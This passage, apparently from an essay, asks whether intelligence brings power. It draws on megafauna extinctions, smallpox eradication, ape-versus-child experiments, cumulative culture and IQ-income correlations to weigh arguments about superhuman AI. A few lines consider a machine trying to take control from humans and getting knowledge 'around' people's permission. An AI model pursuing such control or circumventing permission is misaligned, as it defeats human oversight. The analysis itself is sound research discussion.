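People also move far more than wild land animals do, measured as mass multiplied by the distance travelled in a year. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Milo et al., 2025) puts human movement, including travel in vehicles, at about 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods together.

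All these measures show a very large human effect, but they don't measure control. Cattle, for example, have about as much biomass as people do without controlling the planet.

### The disappearance of large animals

Between about 50,000 and a few thousand years ago, most of the largest land animals died out. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, an Australian relative of the wombat that weighed more than two tonnes. Mammal losses varied greatly by region and body size.

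| Region | Lost, over 1,000 kg | Lost, 10 to 50 kg | Lost, all over 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa south of the Sahara | 1 of 6 | 2 of 69 | 5% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 2 of 5 | 1 of 56 | 8% |
| North Africa and the rest of Eurasia | 8 of 8 | 1 of 41 | 23% |
| North America | 5 of 5 | 9 of 25 | 66% |
| South and Central America | 9 of 9 | 5 of 35 | 55% |
| Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands | 4 of 4 | 10 of 25 | 68% |
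| World | 26 of 33 | 23 of 215 | 34% |

Modern humans evolved in Africa, where few species vanished. They reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago and had spread through the Americas by about 13,000 years ago, and both regions lost most of their large mammals around those times. A common explanation is that African animals had become wary of human ancestors after living alongside them for some two million years, while Australian and American animals had never encountered such hunters.

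The bias towards large animals is also evidence for hunting, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a herd of 100,000 can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters kill 5% of it each year. In the first year they kill 5,000 animals, or one each for 5,000 people. The herd then shrinks by 2% a year and falls below 100 animals after about 340 years. A rabbit population that can grow by half each year would hardly be affected by the same rate of hunting. This assumes that people keep killing the same share as the herd gets scarce, which is plausible if they live mainly on other food and kill large animals whenever they meet them.

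Islands provide something close to a natural experiment, because they went through the same global climate changes but people reached them at different times. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after the mainland species had gone, and disappeared after people arrived. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, had vanished from the coasts of the North Pacific but survived around the uninhabited Commander Islands. A Russian expedition found it there in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known animals by 1768. In New Zealand, the giant flightless birds called moa died out within about two centuries of Polynesian settlement, while the climate was fairly stable. In 2014 Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2,000 people had been enough to wipe out the moa.

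Wrangel Island, in the Arctic Ocean, fits the pattern less well. Mammoths lived there for about 6,000 years after they disappeared from the mainland. But the oldest known human site on the island dates from a few centuries after the last known mammoth, so the people who left it can't have been responsible for the extinction.

### Climate, hunting or both

In North America, the extinctions coincided with both the spread of people and the end of the last ice age. The climate warmed, turned sharply cold for about 1,200 years and then warmed again, while forest and wet tundra replaced much of the dry grassland that mammoths ate. The archaeologist David Meltzer has long argued that the case for hunting lacks direct evidence. Of the 37 genera (groups of related species) that disappeared from the continent, only a handful have been found at sites where people clearly killed them. Mathew Stewart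 and colleagues (2021) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to roughly estimate animal and human populations. They found that large animals declined as temperatures fell, but not that they declined as the human population grew.

Human footprints in New Mexico further complicate the timing. Several dating methods put them at 21,000 to 23,000 years old. If those dates are right, people and mammoths shared North America for about ten thousand years, although the earliest groups may have been too small to have much effect.

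The strongest objection to a purely climatic explanation is that ice sheets had advanced and retreated many times over the previous million years without comparable losses. Genetic evidence also counts against it. Small populations lose genetic variety, so the DNA of living animals carries traces of how numerous their ancestors were. Juraj Bergman and colleagues (2023) reconstructed population histories for 139 large living species and found that 91% had declined, with declines becoming widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. The spread of modern humans predicted this pattern better than climate did. The method can only sample survivors, and its dates depend on assumed mutation rates and generation lengths, but it doesn't require direct evidence of hunting, such as spear points among bones.

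James Chatters and colleagues (2024) analysed the bones of a small child buried in Montana about 12,800 years ago, when people of the Clovis culture lived there. The chemistry of the bones reflected the mother's diet, and mammoth was apparently her largest source of protein. This evidence comes from one person, but it makes it harder to argue that Clovis people hunted mammoths only occasionally.

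In a 2024 review of the worldwide evidence, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues concluded that people were the main cause of the extinctions. Most specialists accept that people contributed, but they still disagree about how much climate mattered. They disagree most about North America and northern Eurasia. In northern Eurasia, species disappeared one after another over some 40,000 years, and cold-adapted animals tended to die out later than warm-adapted ones. In Australia, even the dates are uncertain. It seems very likely that people contributed on most continents, and there is little doubt that they did on islands such as New Zealand. There is weaker evidence that hunters alone would have killed off the mammoths if the climate had stayed the same.

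### The same brains with very different effects

The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils are about 300,000 years old, and those people had brains about as large as ours. Brain shape kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so some of the delay before the first extinctions could reflect a change in how people thought. But that change can't explain later developments such as farming, which began about 11,000 years ago. Human-made mass grew roughly thirtyfold between 1900 and 2020, and human movement has grown about fortyfold since 1850, with no known change in the brains people are born with.

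Steady exponential growth can't explain why human effects on ecosystems appeared so suddenly. When something doubles every 20 years, half of it is always less than 20 years old, so its effects seem sudden even if the cause has been present all along. But 300,000 years of human history contain 15,000 periods of 20 years, and nothing can double 15,000 times. Growth must have been close to zero for nearly all of that time, and then something other than brains must have raised the rate.

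Climate may help explain why farming began when it did. People in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, which is hard to explain unless the warmer and steadier climate played a part. Denser populations and the slow build-up of knowledge may also have contributed.

Human intelligence may still have been necessary for farming and concrete, even if it was not enough to produce them. But the timing shows that a given level of intelligence does not always produce the same amount of power. A person born 100,000 years ago was probably about as intelligent as a civil engineer today, yet changed almost nothing outside their camp.

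The extinctions support a similar conclusion, even without considering technology. People in Africa had modern brains for at least as long as people anywhere else, but Africa kept most of its large mammals. If that is because African animals were warier of humans, the effect of human intelligence depended heavily on how well animals could defend themselves.

### Large effects without intelligence

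Some of the largest changes in the history of life did not involve thought. Cyanobacteria are microbes that get energy from sunlight and release oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, that oxygen began to build up in the air, eventually changing the atmosphere far more than humans have. It also rusted the iron dissolved in the oceans, probably poisoned many organisms, and eventually allowed animals to exist.

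Organisms without human intelligence can also change ecosystems quickly. In 1918 the steamship *Makambo* ran aground at Lord Howe Island, between Australia and New Zealand, and black rats got ashore. Within about a decade, five kinds of native bird had died out. Rats are fairly clever, but the damage came from their appetite for eggs and chicks. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which has no brain, infects the skin through which frogs and other amphibians absorb water and salts. In severe cases, the loss of salts stops the heart. Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked the disease to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct.

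Rats and the fungus reached most of their victims with human help, the rats on ships and the fungus largely through trade in live amphibians. Their effects are therefore also unintended human effects, which complicates the comparison for them but not for cyanobacteria, which had no human help.

These cases show that a large effect on ecosystems isn't by itself evidence of intelligence. Intelligence could still be one of several causes of such effects.

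In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether intelligence reliably wins, pointing out that species of every level of intelligence live side by side. Elephants have not beaten gnats, do not rule them and do not obviously control the environment more than gnats do. If greater intelligence generally led to dominance, we would expect more intelligent species to dominate less intelligent ones at every level.

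Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, so an elephant would gain little by ruling gnats. Elephants also change their surroundings a lot. They push over trees, open up woodland and dig for water that other animals then drink, though probably more because of their weight than their intelligence. But Grace seems right that control doesn't rise steadily with intelligence among other animals. Humans are the one exceptional case, and from one case we can't tell whether control would keep rising with intelligence, jumps once at some threshold, or also depends on having hands and speech.

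Biomass alone can't explain the human effect on ecosystems. Antarctic krill are a single species with nearly the same biomass as humans. They are an important food for whales and penguins, but they have not halved the world's plant biomass or covered land in asphalt. Krill also differ from people in nearly every respect besides intelligence, so the comparison doesn't single out intelligence as the reason.

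### How much of it anyone intended

Hunters killed mammoths for food. In the worked example above, the herd takes about 34 years to halve, so an old hunter might remember a larger herd, but nobody could have known that the species was disappearing across a continent. Likewise, nobody cleared a forest to reduce the world's plant mass or burned coal to warm the climate.

Sometimes the effect was the opposite of what people wanted. Whalers and other hunters reduced the biomass of sea mammals about fivefold, even though whaling companies needed whales to catch in later years. Each crew gained from catching one more whale, while all the crews shared the losses from the decline. Milo and colleagues estimate that fishing and whaling have halved the movement of marine animals since 1850. These declines are strong evidence that humans affect ecosystems, but they are also evidence against human control,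 because the whalers lost something they were trying to keep.

Intelligence may still have caused the unintended effects. If spears and harpoons are products of human thought, a less intelligent species would not have killed so many mammoths or whales. But only effects that somebody wanted can be evidence of directed control.

People intend many of their effects on ecosystems. The 630 million tonnes of livestock exist because people bred and fed them, and people choose to travel. Every building in the trillion tonnes of human-made mass had a purpose, but no one chose the total, so we can't count all of the human effect on ecosystems as control.

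### The case for intelligence

People who think general intelligence has large causal effects can accept nearly everything above. They can reply that we need to explain why one species does so many different things, takes them up so quickly, and does many of them on purpose, rather than why its effect is so large.

Speed is the weakest of these points, because other species have also changed ecosystems too fast for native species to adapt. People have transformed the land within a few thousand years, whereas cyanobacteria took hundreds of millions to fill the air with oxygen. An elephant generation is about 25 years, so elephants have had far too little time to evolve much of a defence. But the rats on Lord Howe needed only a decade to do their damage, and the fungus crossed continents within a human lifetime.

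The breadth of human effects is a better argument. Many other animals do one impressive thing. Leafcutter ants farm fungus, as their ancestors did tens of millions of years before people planted wheat, and beavers build dams. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played captive beavers the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, and they piled building material against it even though there was no leak. They were apparently responding to a sound that usually accompanies a leak. This response works very well in a stream, but it can't produce canals, irrigation or a decision to leave the river alone. People have done all three without evolving new teeth or instincts.

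We would expect this breadth if general intelligence caused much of the human effect on ecosystems. The rats and the fungus, by contrast, do more or less the same thing wherever they go. But breadth doesn't show how much of people's flexibility comes from their individual minds and how much from what they inherit from others. Grace thinks more of it is inherited from others.

The clearest examples of control are the two diseases that people have deliberately eradicated. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it in 1967, and at first the main plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in each affected country. In eastern Nigeria, William Foege and his colleagues had already run short of vaccine, so they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case to stop the virus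 from spreading. This worked with far fewer doses, and the campaign adopted it widely. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Unlike beavers, the people running the campaign stated a goal, predicted how the virus would spread, checked the results constantly, and changed their method when a better one appeared. The outcome is also hard to explain any other way, since smallpox had persisted for many centuries and showed no sign of dying out on its own.

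Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed cattle and their wild relatives, was the second disease that people eradicated. Researchers developed a cheap and effective vaccine around 1960 and later a version that lasted for weeks without refrigeration, so herders and local health workers could carry it to remote places on foot. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

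The rinderpest campaign controlled the virus as planned, but it also changed the savanna in ways its planners did not intend. Vaccinating cattle around the Serengeti, in East Africa, also stopped the disease from reaching wildebeest. Their numbers rose from about a quarter of a million in the early 1960s to well over a million by the late 1970s. The larger herds ate more grass, which left less fuel for fires, so more trees survived.

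These two successes are also a small sample from a longer list of eradication attempts. The World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up that goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had developed resistance to insecticides and money had run short. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, missed its original deadline of 2000 by many years. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it infected only humans, nearly everyone who caught it had a visible rash, and one vaccination gave protection for years. Even so, almost two centuries passed between Edward Jenner's test of a vaccine in 1796 and the end of the disease. For most of that time, the main obstacle was delivering vaccine to people in every country at once, rather than knowing what to do.

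### What this implies about greater intelligence

The evidence is strongest for the total effect of having human intelligence rather than none. Without it there would have been no smallpox campaign, no dams in places where an animal building by instinct would never put them, and almost certainly no trillion tonnes of buildings and roads. This is good evidence that intelligence was necessary for the flexible and deliberate part of what humans have done. But most of the effects appeared only after a long delay, which is evidence that intelligence was not sufficient.

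Evidence from ecosystems can't be used to separate the effects of general intelligence from those of hands, speech or living in large groups, because it includes no case in which one of these was present without the others.

This evidence can't show what further effect being more intelligent than a human would have, because every figure here, from the mass of livestock to the date of the last smallpox case, comes from people with human brains. Someone who expects great things from superhuman minds can argue that human minds achieved all this despite being slow and forgetful. A skeptic can argue that human power grew enormously while human brains stayed the same, so brains were not what limited it. The record fits both readings, and only a period in which people became much more intelligent while their tools and numbers stayed fixed could distinguish them. The record contains no such period.

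The species that humans harmed never planned a defence. Mammoths may have learned to fear people, and mosquitoes evolved resistance to insecticides, but neither could work out what people would do next or agree with one another to stop it. A machine trying to take control from humans would face opponents who can do both.

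## Humans, other apes and accumulated culture

Chimpanzees are much more like people than krill or cyanobacteria are. They have hands, live in groups and use simple tools, and their lineage split from ours some six or seven million years ago. Today there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people do with their forests.

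### The chimpanzee argument

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion argue that evolution had only a few million years to make human brains different from chimpanzee brains, so the difference should be fairly small, yet humans are vastly more powerful. If a modest improvement to an ape's brain eventually enabled humans to reach the Moon, they reason, a machine modestly more intelligent than humans might have equally dramatic effects.

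Yudkowsky uses the comparison to test objections in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. Chollet had pointed out that even the cleverest people do not have extraordinary power. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, we could see that the cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets and conclude that no human can walk on the Moon.

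This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the human range sets a limit on what a machine could do. But it shows that a cleverer machine would be powerful only if the difference between the two species' brains really is "modest". The two species share about 95% of their genetic material by Yudkowsky's count, and human brains are three to four times as large. Yudkowsky doesn't think size explains much, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, and humans would have appeared much sooner if scaling up an early ape's brain had been enough. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, and nobody has measured how much better they are. The two brains might differ greatly in their ability to think despite the similarity in genes. In that case a large improvement in thinking had a large effect, and we should expect another such effect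 only from another large improvement.

He argues separately that extra thinking kept being useful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew, so more thinking must have kept helping them to leave descendants. That seems right, but we can't infer from it what they were thinking about. They might have been inventing better traps, or learning a growing number of things from their elders.

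Yudkowsky also describes the main difficulty with his argument. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. If we attribute nuclear weapons to writing and to the number of people sharing what they know, we can't also attribute them to the power of a single human brain.

### The power of stored discoveries

Many animals have traditions. Some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, for example, and others do not. But human culture is far more complex and clearly builds on itself over time, as Dean, Vale and colleagues point out in *Human cumulative culture* (2015). The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this accumulation, not individuals' raw problem-solving ability, made people powerful. He draws on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who since the 1980s have modelled culture as a second system of inheritance alongside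 genes.

In their account, people copy those who seem skilled or successful, usually without knowing which parts of the behaviour matter. Most copies are slightly worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or insight, and the next learners copy those. Over many generations, this can produce a technique that no individual could have designed and nobody fully understands.

One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, and the remaining cyanide can take years to cause visible harm, so a sensible person experimenting with the recipe would probably conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa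 without the whole method, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs in some places there.

A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues supports the idea that techniques can improve without anyone understanding them. Students adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each student saw some of the previous student's attempts and results. The wheels got faster along each chain of students, but the later students understood the physics no better than the earlier ones.

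Grace argues that without culture, human-level intelligence gets you almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Grace compares two imaginary people, Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also use banks and instant messages to coordinate with strangers, whereas Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

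That is an exaggeration, since Stone Age people had fire, spears and clothing, but the comparison shows that what people inherit has an enormous effect. It can't show that intelligence has a small effect, because Bob would have had very little to inherit if Alice and her neighbours had had the brains of chimpanzees.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including with tools. Unlike intelligence, techne has improved enormously over recorded history, and it also varies more from person to person. They infer that if machines overtake human techne, they will probably do so over a long period, which would give human organisations a chance to control them.

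The distinction is useful, but the inference also needs a premise about how fast the machine improves, because the spread among people measures only how far it has to go. Suppose the most capable person has a thousand times the techne of the least capable. A machine that doubles its techne every ten years takes a century to cross that range, and one that doubles every month takes ten months.

### The same tests for children and apes

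If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at all kinds of mental tasks. If people mainly have a talent for learning from one another, children should do better only on social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up in close contact with people.

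Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach food or a toy. The social tasks involved copying a solution someone had demonstrated, following a person's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

Children and chimpanzees each succeeded in about 68% of the physical trials, and orangutans in about 59%. In the social trials, children succeeded 74% of the time and the apes 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special skills for taking part in a culture, not just more general intelligence, and that they acquire most of their other advantages through that culture.

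The result is strong evidence against a uniform human advantage at the age of two, but adults are the ones who build rockets. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead and the apes had hardly improved. This may be because the children had absorbed two more years of culture or because human brains go on developing for longer, and the test scores fit both explanations.

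The tasks may also be too crude to detect some important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored much as the apes had on the same tasks, despite having far smaller brains. If the tasks barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two think equally well about physical things.

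Toddlers can also invent tool use without much help from culture. For *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, researchers turned 12 techniques of wild chimpanzees and orangutans, such as cracking nuts, into games with stickers as prizes. Children aged two to three and a half invented the tool use in 11 of them without any demonstration. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* reviews older research suggesting that children are also more willing than chimpanzees to abandon a learned solution when a more efficient one is available. This willingness to switch looks more like flexible thinking than skill at copying.

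### A box with three stages

The tests above measure individuals. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, by Dean, Kendal and colleagues, tested whether a group could build on its own discoveries, using a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better reward, and turning a dial released the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

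| | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children aged 3 to 4 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys (about 20) | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In other groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to complete all three stages, but her companions did little better. The children helped one another. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases of a child giving instructions such as "push that button there" and 215 of a child giving away a sticker, and saw no animal do either. Every child who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others' actions, and children who received more instruction tended to get further. The researchers concluded in 2012 that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity.

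The first experiment did not test children alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), by Eva Reindl and colleagues, including Dean, did, and some children reached the final stage without help. Help may have made success quicker or more common in the first experiment, but it was not necessary. The experiments therefore show that children are much better than chimpanzees at this kind of problem, but not how much of the advantage comes from culture. The psychologist Victoria Horner had already said in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that cumulative culture might be extremely rare in chimpanzees rather than totally absent.

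Two experiments in 2024 used tasks that the animals failed to solve alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts to any that fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. None of them managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned how to do it from them.

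Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees, whose brains have at most about a million neurons. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Untrained colonies had access to the box for up to 24 days, and no bee opened it. When trained bees demonstrated the solution, 5 of 15 observers learned it. The researchers could train the demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward after the first step.

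Both experiments show that animals can learn from others something they don't invent alone, which many researchers had thought only people could do. But humans supplied the inventions, so the experiments don't show a group of chimpanzees or bees improving a technique on its own, let alone repeatedly.

There is some evidence that wild chimpanzees accumulate culture on a small scale. In 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic signs of past migration with the foraging techniques at 35 research sites across Africa. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share the most complex techniques, which use several tools in sequence. We would expect this if such techniques are hard to invent and are spread by females moving to new groups. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued the same year that other animals also accumulate culture, but that human culture is distinctive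 because it seems able to keep expanding without limit.

If even bees can learn a technique they could not invent themselves, the cultural account cannot explain human power by the ability to learn from others alone. People must also copy more accurately, invent more often or understand more of what they copy, and at least the last two seem a lot like intelligence.

### Explorers who starved

Henrich's historical evidence includes expeditions of capable, well-equipped Europeans who died in places where local people raised families. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led a British expedition of 129 men in two ships to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all the men died. The Netsilik Inuit lived in the area, using clothing, snow houses and seal-hunting techniques suited to it. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island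 from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and his crew stayed healthy.

Franklin's party was also much larger than Amundsen's, which had seven men. When Franklin's men abandoned their ships in 1848, 105 of them were still alive, and the surrounding land and ice may not have been able to feed that many people, however much they knew.

The Australian expedition of Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills makes a better comparison because one man survived. In April 1861, Burke, Wills and John King returned to their depot at Cooper Creek after crossing the continent, but the party waiting there had left that day. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers began making their own nardoo flour, ate large amounts of it and grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin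 B1, and the explorers probably left out steps in the Yandruwandha preparation that reduced the enzyme's effect. Burke also drove some of the Yandruwandha away by firing his gun. He and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a rescue party found him in September.

King had no obvious advantage in intelligence over Burke and Wills, so his survival is good evidence for the value of belonging to a community with local knowledge. Some of that value came from gifts of food rather than from anything he learned. The explorers also had only weeks to work out what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations, so their failure doesn't show what intelligence can do with more time.

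### Tasmania

If shared knowledge makes people powerful, a group that becomes small and isolated should lose some of that knowledge even though its members are as intelligent as before. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones at older sites there, but the fish bones disappear a little under 4,000 years ago and the bone tools at about the same time. Europeans who arrived in the late eighteenth century described Tasmanians using a much smaller set of tools than mainland Australians had.

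Henrich's model assumes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who can learn from one another, α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much copies vary. A larger population has more chances to produce someone who surpasses the original. Average skill stays the same when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, the population must be about 620 to maintain the skill, and for a harder skill with a ratio of 9, about 4,550. A population of 4,000, roughly the size Henrich gives for Tasmania, would get better at the first skill and slowly worse at the second.

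Critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the number and complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on how many people share them. Seals and shellfish were plentiful in Tasmania, and seals are much fattier than most fish, so giving up fishing may have been a reasonable choice. People may have used bone tools to make fitted clothing that they later stopped wearing. Colonists also killed or displaced most Tasmanians before anyone had carefully recorded their knowledge.

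In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that population size does not explain past changes in technology. They pointed out that people don't always copy the best performer, and that studies of living and recent societies disagree about whether population size matters. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found that larger populations on Pacific islands had more kinds of fishing tools, but they compared only ten societies, and research on hunter-gatherers elsewhere has often found no such relationship. The Tasmanian case is probably too uncertain to be strong evidence. It is more certain that skills can disappear when too few people learn them, because one craft that died with its last practitioner would be enough to show it.

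### What culture requires of a brain

Grace's Alice and Bob both have human brains but differ in culture. Apes raised in human homes allow the opposite comparison, between different brains in the same culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son Donald. At first Gua was ahead of Donald in some ways, including responding to spoken requests. After nine months she had not learned to say a word, although Donald had begun to copy her food calls.

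The bonobo Kanzi, who grew up among researchers in the United States, did much better. In a test with 660 spoken requests, many of them strange and new to him, he responded correctly to 72%, and a two-year-old girl to 66%. He also learned to strike sharp flakes from stones. But the girl went on to speak in full sentences, while Kanzi continued to communicate mostly with one or two symbols at a time. Growing up among people gave him abilities that wild bonobos don't show, but far fewer than a child gains that way.

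Children who grow up without human company fail to develop normally, and Chollet treats this as evidence that civilisation supplies most of our intelligence. Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's essay that the visual part of the brain also fails to develop without light in childhood, but nobody concludes that the light contains the instructions for seeing. A brain can evolve to depend on anything that is always present, whether light or other people. The evidence from these children shows that a human brain needs company to develop normally, but not how much that company contributes to the finished mind.

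The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a central role in explaining human success. He builds on John Tooby and Irven DeVore's 1987 proposal that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". People can work out a new trap or poison within one lifetime, while the animals and plants they target need many generations to evolve defences. Pinker thinks this kind of reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation. Knowledge and language each make the other more useful, because people can use language to share what they know.

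Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied in 2011 that reasoning alone could not produce Arctic clothing or a kayak, because no individual could work out all the necessary details. That is probably true, but Pinker doesn't claim that individuals work alone. The two sides still disagree about how improvements arise, particularly how many come from people who understood what they were changing. The manioc recipe may have developed with little understanding, but linear algebra must have required a great deal, because people don't prove theorems through copying errors and selection.

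Evidence from orangutans suggests that social learning and individual intelligence may also evolve together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to members of both species living in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans solved them better (*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*). The researchers suggest that natural selection for learning from others also improved the Sumatrans' ability to learn alone. If the same thing happened in our own ancestors, we can't neatly separate how much of human power comes from brains and how much from culture.

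### A mind that starts with the library

A child takes twenty years or more to absorb a small part of what humanity knows, whereas an AI system starts with much of the written record. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She concedes that, if so, her objection may have little effect on the conclusion that such systems could outcompete people.

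The two accounts still lead to different expectations about which improvements would matter most.

| Change to the machine | If individual thinking matters most | If shared knowledge matters most |
|---|---|---|
| It reasons much better but has the same knowledge | Large gain in power | Modest gain until it adds to the knowledge |
| It reasons no better but shares discoveries perfectly among many copies | Modest gain | Large gain |
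| It reasons as well as a person but has no access to human knowledge | It rediscovers a lot on its own | It does little better than Alice |

Grace thinks a machine twice as clever as any person would have the same technology as everyone else plus whatever it could add, rather than technology twice as good. Even a very clever individual adds little compared with a whole society. She allows for exceptions where society can do no more than its best individual. For example, if no mathematician can solve a certain problem, a machine only slightly better than the best mathematician could solve it and so surpass all of humanity on that problem.

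Yudkowsky sets out the case that people have already gained most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. Going from no accumulated knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and a species can take that first step only once. If that step explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, advances beyond the human level need not bring a comparable gain.

He answers that human communication may be far from its limit. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, and nobody can make a thousand Einsteins who read each other's minds. He also asks why such large gains followed printing if speech and writing had already delivered most of the benefit. And he doubts that human thought has reached its limit, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

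Arithmetic supports him on copying. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) argues that accurate copying allows culture to accumulate. If each generation has a 50% chance of passing on a technique, the technique lasts two generations on average. At 99% it lasts 100, and at 99.9% it lasts 1,000. These gains in how long a technique lasts do not shrink as copying approaches perfection. But 100 generations already gives people plenty of time to improve a technique, so the next tenfold increase may be worth less than the last.

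The cultural account is therefore only partly reassuring about AI. It gives a reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman mind would quickly outdo humanity, but also a reason to expect a great deal from many machines that share everything they learn. These machines would still depend on recorded knowledge. In the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one commenter doubts that even today's methods and computing power would have achieved much in 1950, without an internet to learn from.

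Not everything people know is written down. Grace points out that people learn by copying habits, and that a factory's owner benefits from its builders' work without being able to explain it. A machine would have to get this unwritten knowledge by watching people, asking them or experimenting, and it would need their permission or a way around it.

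## Test scores, earnings and power among people

Comparing people with one another avoids many of the problems of comparing humans with apes, and there is far more data. Psychologists have tested the intelligence of millions of people, and tax offices have records of what many of them later earned. If small gains in intelligence brought much more power, high scorers should hold most of the money and important jobs.

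### What scores predict

In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined earlier studies that had tested people when they were young and followed them into adulthood. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) lists the correlations it found alongside those from other meta-analyses. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores predict an outcome perfectly, and 0 that they don't help to predict it.

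| Outcome | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |
| Happiness | 0.05 |

Test scores predict education best, which is unsurprising because school work resembles the tests. They are much worse at predicting who gets their way with other people. In negotiation, a fairly direct contest between two people who want different things, the correlation is close to zero, although this estimate comes from only five studies with 862 people.

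Few things predict income much better than test scores, which correlate with it at 0.20. Parents' income also correlates with it at 0.20, the person's own education at 0.29, and conscientiousness at 0.07.

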